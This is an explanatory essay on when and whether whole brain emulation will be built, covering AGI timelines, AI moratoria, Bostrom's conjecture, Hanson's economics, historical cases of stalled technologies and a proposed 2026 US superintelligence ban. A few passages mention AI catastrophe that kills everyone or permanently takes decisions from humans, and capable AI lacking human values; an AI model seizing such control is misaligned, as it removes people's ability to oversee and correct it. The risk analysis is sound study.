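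The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Schons assumes roughly today's AI and laboratories, while the memo's forecast is based on an AGI with robots, factories and billions of dollars. Five years from AGI to emulation seems a more reasonable guess than one year. AGI in 2035 would then bring emulation in about 2040, several years before the late 2040s. AGI in 2055 would come too late to help if Schons's optimistic schedule is right, but could still bring emulation decades sooner if his later dates are right.

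### Four ways AI could turn out

If AI stalls well short of AGI, researchers will still have their current brain-mapping tools, and emulation can continue on roughly its present schedule. The main risk is that funders will have held back money while waiting for AGI. The memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would shorten the time from AGI to emulation by only about 0.3 months, because AI would soon redo or surpass most of the earlier work. A funder who believed this might reasonably spend nothing. If every funder did so for 15 years and AGI never arrived, emulation could be up to 15 years late. A fall in AI investment would make GPUs and programmers cheaper but might lead Google to cut its work on connectomics.

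If AI succeeds and enough people still want emulation, it would arrive earlier. Some people would want it to preserve their own minds. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected strong demand for sufficiently realistic virtual test animals, because experiments on them would be faster and cheaper. An economy with AGI might be so much richer that even a $10 billion emulation would be a modest purchase.

AI could also end interest in whole brain emulation by meeting the same needs. Doctors might use it to predict the effects of drugs well enough without emulations. Families might accept an AI model trained on a dead relative's messages and recordings, even though it would only simulate that person. Emulation research would then stop for lack of customers, and would be prevented altogether if interest never returned. A long delay is more likely, since AI would also lower the cost of emulation and a single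 determined group might be enough to achieve it.

A catastrophe caused by AI would prevent emulation if it killed everyone or permanently took the decision away from humans, unless a surviving AI emulated human brains for its own purposes. The AI would need brains or scans to work from. If people survived and kept control of their future, the catastrophe would delay emulation, as any other collapse would. Forecasters disagree widely about the risk, as the 2022 tournament showed.

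The chance that AI prevents emulation can be written as

a × (c + (1 − c) × n)

where a is the chance that AGI arrives before emulation, c the chance that it then causes a catastrophe that rules emulation out, and n the chance that otherwise nobody ever wants an emulation enough to build one. With invented values of 80 percent for a, 5 percent for c and 20 percent for n, the result is 19 percent. Catastrophe accounts for 4 points of this and indifference for 15. Anyone who thinks lasting indifference is very unlikely, say 2 percent, gets a total of about 5.5 percent.

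### If governments paused AI

According to the memo, emulation would matter most if governments recognised the dangers of AI and agreed to stop developing it further. If AI continued to improve freely, it would soon surpass emulations. During a moratorium, copies of trusted people might provide extra intelligence without the risks of a more powerful AI. The memo estimates only about a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful in this way and governments coordinate.

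Emulation would also have to arrive before the moratorium broke down. Suppose that an emulation takes T months to build and that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner then raises the chance of success by approximately

Δ × h × exp(−hT)

Finishing sooner raises the chance of success most when h, the hazard rate of the moratorium ending, equals 1/T, where T is the project's length. For a 12-month project, the moratorium would then have a 37 percent chance of lasting long enough, and finishing 0.3 months sooner would add less than one percentage point. Early spending on emulation therefore looks like a poor way to prepare for a moratorium.

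The calculation assumes that AGI already exists when the pause begins and that governments let researchers use it to study brains. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, emulation would advance only as fast as ordinary laboratory work, and the pause would need to last about 22 years to reach Schons's date. With a 5 percent chance of collapse per year, the pause would have a 33 percent chance of lasting that long. Governments might improve those odds by moving AI researchers and chips to brain research, or they might extend the ban to emulation, since some people consider emulation itself dangerous.

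## Would a surviving civilisation be bound to build it?

If governments extended an AI pause to emulation, a civilisation with working laboratories and chip factories would be deliberately leaving a feasible technology unbuilt. Some people doubt that any society could keep this up for ever. Their argument has four premises:

1. Emulation is physically possible.
2. Scientific research continues.
3. Somebody would gain by building an emulation.
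4. Nobody can stop everyone who would gain, for ever.

If all four premises are true, somebody eventually builds a whole brain emulation, and disruptions only delay it. The second premise is false if humanity dies out or stagnates permanently after a collapse. The other three could be false even in a peaceful and prosperous world.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed a general version of the argument in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture includes no date and is compatible with long delays.

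*Technological completion conjecture*, an online encyclopedia entry, overstates Bostrom's conjecture by extending it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow and omitting the word "effectively". With that word, a few hobbyists tinkering in a stagnant world would not satisfy the conjecture's condition. The original also concerns capabilities, not particular technologies. Running a human-level mind on a computer is arguably an important basic capability, but AGI would provide it without anyone scanning a brain. Bostrom could therefore be right even if nobody ever built an emulation, unless something that only emulation offers, such as continuing a particular person's mind, also counts as important and basic.

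Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, either because a capability is possible in principle but too hard to reach with any amount of effort, or because people never develop it even though research continues. A permanent ban on emulation would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes that no such ban lasts, so it cannot be used as evidence that bans fail.

### Whether some level of detail is enough

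The first premise depends on several assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list in the roadmap.

| Assumption | What it means | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour | No ordinary computer could run an emulation |
| Scale separation | Below some level of detail, a model can leave out the individual small parts | No model at a single level could be an emulation |
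| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them | The model would follow the wrong rules |
| Simulation tractability | Somebody can build a computer able to run the model | Emulation would stay out of reach, as in 20 percent of Sandberg's scenarios |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | Emulation would be possible but harder |

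Sandberg and Bostrom explain scale separation with the example of a laser. Its atoms interact with light in complicated ways, yet a model can predict the beam accurately without simulating individual atoms. In turbulent water, by contrast, nobody can predict the large movements without simulating the small ones. For emulation to work, the brain must be like the laser, with some scale at which a model can leave out the finer detail. That scale might be the synapse, where a simple rule about signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also be one level lower, where the concentration of a chemical could stand in for its individual molecules.

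Experimenters have found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, which shows that small disturbances in a brain sometimes grow. This does little to weaken the case for emulation, since most proposed emulations would model every neuron. The case would be much weaker if the positions of single molecules routinely had such effects and did not average out.

At the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail between simple spiking neurons and a model of each cell's chemistry. Two thought less detail might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes. The workshop probably included few sceptics, because everyone there had accepted an invitation to discuss how to emulate a brain.

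Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level of detail is enough, though simulations of particular circuits could still be useful. In that case a ban or a disaster would make no difference to whether emulation was achieved, but people might take a very long time to find out that it was impossible. The obvious test is to build detailed models and see whether they work, but failure could also mean that the scans were too coarse or the recordings too few. A civilisation could therefore abandon a feasible technology because decades of bad models had convinced everyone that it was impossible.

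### Who would gain

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Sandberg's lower limit on computing costs, has made the most detailed economic case for the third premise. He guesses that machines able to replace human workers will cause the next great economic change, and that the first such machines will be emulations, within about a century. An employer could then train one emulated worker and make thousands of copies. Hanson expects competition to fill most jobs with copies of the thousand or so people best suited to them, and to push wages down almost to the cost of running the hardware. The economy might double every month or so, compared with every 15 years in the industrial era.

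A ban would be very fragile in such a world. Suppose every country banned emulations except one with a thousandth of the world's output. If that country's economy doubled every month while the others barely grew, it would match the rest of the world in ten months. Hanson points out that those who adopted farming and industry quickly came to dominate those who kept to older ways.

He also admits that his estimates of future growth extrapolate from a few poorly understood data points. His second guess is a larger problem, because it looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did a decade ago. If AI can do the same work for less, a country that permits emulations will gain little and will not outgrow its neighbours. Cheap AI therefore weakens the fourth premise as well as the third, because a ban could survive even if a few countries permitted emulations.

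Some people would still want to survive as emulations. The third premise requires only one buyer with enough money, and in a rich enough world there might be many. But a billionaire with a failing body has much less influence over a government than an industry that doubles every month.

### Three technologies that stalled

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that might stop people from building machines more intelligent than humans, even if they were able to. The list applies equally well to emulation. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how long disinclination and prevention can last.

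From 1958 to 1965, American engineers on Project Orion designed a spacecraft that would be propelled by small nuclear bombs exploding behind it. They flew a model using chemical explosives in 1959. A treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space in 1963, but Orion was already in trouble because NASA had chosen chemical rockets for the Moon and the Air Force could not say what it needed the ship for. Nobody has revived the project in the sixty years since. Emulation could fail in the same way if funders choose AI instead. A ban on emulation would be harder to enforce, though, because a brain model can run unnoticed in a data centre, while only a government with nuclear weapons could have built Orion and other countries would have detected its tests.

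Supersonic airliners stalled after they had entered service. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, only two airlines flew it, and the United States had prohibited civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Passengers could reach the same cities more cheaply on slower aircraft. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the prohibition. If supersonic passenger flights return, they will have been delayed by a few decades. An emulation project that failed commercially could have a similar second chance, provided somebody had kept the skills.

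Human reproductive cloning is the closest parallel to emulation. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Those odds would be unacceptable for human children, and many countries forbid the attempt. Yet the US Congress has never managed to pass a ban, and there is no confirmed human clone anywhere. This seems to be largely because few people want a clone enough to risk a damaged child, and fertility clinics can help most of those who want a baby. As with emulation, the objections are mainly moral, a fairly small laboratory could do much of the work, and the remaining demand comes from people with unusual wishes.

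The bans on cloning babies have also left most of the underlying science alone. Researchers have made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Governments might likewise forbid anyone to run a human emulation while continuing to pay for brain maps, and such a ban would not stop the technology from getting easier.

All three cases are also recent, and the longest gap is about sixty years, no longer than some of the delays that a depression or a long emergency could cause. They are good evidence that a society can leave a feasible technology alone for decades, but almost no evidence about whether it could do so for millennia.

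### Reasons for restraint

The objection that would apply soonest is that emulations might suffer, because it applies even to emulated mice. Most early models will be faulty. If an accurate mouse emulation can feel pain, a faulty one might be in constant distress, and a laboratory could run thousands of them overnight. Sandberg has suggested that researchers should assume an emulated animal has whatever feelings the original had, and treat it accordingly. They could pause a model that showed signs of distress or disable its pain pathways, which can't be done as cleanly in a living mouse. Virtual animals might also replace many living ones in drug tests. These considerations support strict rules for experiments more than a ban, although no one knows how to confirm from a model's activity that it feels anything.

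The leading scanning methods destroy the brain, so a healthy volunteer would die, and philosophers disagree about whether the resulting emulation would be the same person or only a copy. But the first emulation would need only brains donated after death. A government could outlaw the scanning of living people without delaying the first emulation.

Concentrated power is a more lasting worry. The 80,000 Hours career profile *Whole brain emulation* warns that digital people would not age or die, so their values could become fixed for a very long time, in the worst cases under a stable totalitarian regime. Hanson also forecasts concentrated power, with the descendants of a tiny fraction of humanity running almost everything. He expects most ordinary humans to retire comfortably on their investments, but this would not help people who have none. Fear of concentrated power might not lead to restraint,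 however, because a government that expected a rival to copy its best generals and engineers might hurry to copy its own first.

The last objection is that emulation research would speed up dangerous AI. Some people who hold this view think a finished human emulation would be very valuable, but they worry about unfinished ones. Emulation needs so many separate advances that a project will most likely stall partway, leaving behind partial models, such as an accurate account of how neurons learn. AI developers could use these long before anyone could emulate a whole person. On one version of the argument, a project that solves anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm. Secrecy would not help much, because such a large effort would leak. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data could increase the danger, since the result might be highly capable without having human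 values.

80,000 Hours, drawing on Bostrom's later work, makes the related point that AI borrowing from the brain without copying it whole may be less safe than other kinds. It adds that emulation might not remove the danger from other AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two risky transitions.

Several replies weaken this argument. Mapping a brain's wiring reveals little about how its neurons learn, so even some of the critics make a tentative exception for connectomics. AI has also progressed very quickly with little help from neuroscience. If emulation researchers stopped, others would still be looking for the brain's methods. One company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million to do so. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI, and so easier to keep from misbehaving.

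The argument that emulation research could bring AGI forward would also stop applying once AGI exists, so it is a reason to wait for some decades at most. The objections about suffering and power could last much longer, but people might come to think that better methods or institutions had resolved them.

### Whether any law would apply

No country appears to have a law that mentions whole brain emulation. Laws on animal research protect living animals, so a laboratory would need permission to kill a mouse for scanning but probably not to run the mouse's emulation.

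The closest thing to a ban on emulation is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Whether it would cover an emulation depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A good human emulation would match human abilities by design, so it would seem to fit. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrower definition in the bill's text: a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. That definition would probably not cover a single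 emulation running at normal speed, since it would perform like the person it came from, but it might cover one running five times as fast.

A separate clause could cover even the slower one. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the bill also lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. An emulated AI researcher would have that capacity, especially after copying, but an emulated fly or mouse would not, so the early steps towards human emulation could continue.

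The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new federal department had written rules. An emulation comes from a scan and needs no training in the usual sense. But if regulators counted the runs used to set its parameters as training, 20,000 GPUs each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in about six days.

Defence lawyers could argue that an emulated person is not an AI, because US law generally defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, and an emulated person might have objectives of their own. The emulation's survival could depend on this argument, since the proposed department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. People who built a superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison.

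None of this is law, and Cappelletti writes in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since talked about a narrower bill against AI that improves itself, which would be even less likely to affect brain mapping. Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. The moratorium would hardly delay emulation, since existing data centres hold far more than 20,000 GPUs.

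An American ban would leave other countries free to continue. Two of the largest brain simulations so far ran in China. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, because it would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad.

### How long restraint would have to last

If the world refused to build emulations for 500 years and then changed its mind, the refusal would only have delayed them. Restraint would prevent emulation only if every society able to build one held back until no such societies were left.

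To put the fourth premise in numbers, suppose ten countries are able to build an emulation, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of building one or letting somebody else do so. The combined hazard rate b is about 1 percent a year. The chance that every country holds back is 37 percent for a century, 5 percent for three centuries, and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand years. At any constant rate, however low, some country eventually builds an emulation or allows one if civilisation lasts long enough.

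The rate need not stay constant, though. If interest in emulation faded, so that b fell by a fraction δ each year, the chance that nobody ever builds one would be about

exp(−b/δ)

If b, the yearly chance that someone builds it, starts at 1 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value each year, the chance that it is never built is 61 percent. Permanent restraint does not require perfect enforcement if the temptation fades fast enough. Cloning may be following this path. Emulation might too, if AI met most of the needs that motivate it and a few generations grew up thinking of uploading as an odd idea from the past.

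Falling costs would make a ban harder to enforce. If a human emulation cost $30 billion at first and the price halved every five and a half years, as the price of mapping a neuron has, it would cost about $30 million after 55 years. Inspectors could probably find a project with 16,000 microscopes, and at first they would have to watch only a few governments and very large companies. Two generations later, they might have to watch every university. A strict ban would slow the fall in costs by closing the laboratories that work on whole brains, but medical research would still fund better microscopes, and the AI industry would still fund better chips.

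Hanson doubts that half-hearted worldwide controls would work even partially, because they favour whoever is best at evading them. He was writing about attempts to limit reproduction, but emulations that can copy themselves raise the same difficulty. A world government with AI monitoring might succeed where a treaty would fail, but a regime that powerful would be one of the dangers people hope to avoid by banning emulation. If humanity spread to other stars, each settlement would have to maintain the ban independently, with messages between them taking years or centuries to arrive.

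Restraint could also become permanent because civilisation ended first. If a catastrophe that permanently removes the ability to build emulations has a hazard rate e, and b stays constant, the chance that it comes before anyone gives in is

e / (e + b)

The extinction estimates from experts in the 2022 tournament correspond to an e of about 0.08 percent a year. If that rate continued indefinitely and b were 1 percent, as in the ten-country example, restraint would have only a 7 percent chance of lasting until extinction. For that chance to reach 89 percent, b would have to be 0.01 percent, which means the world would have to be a hundred times less likely to give in each year.
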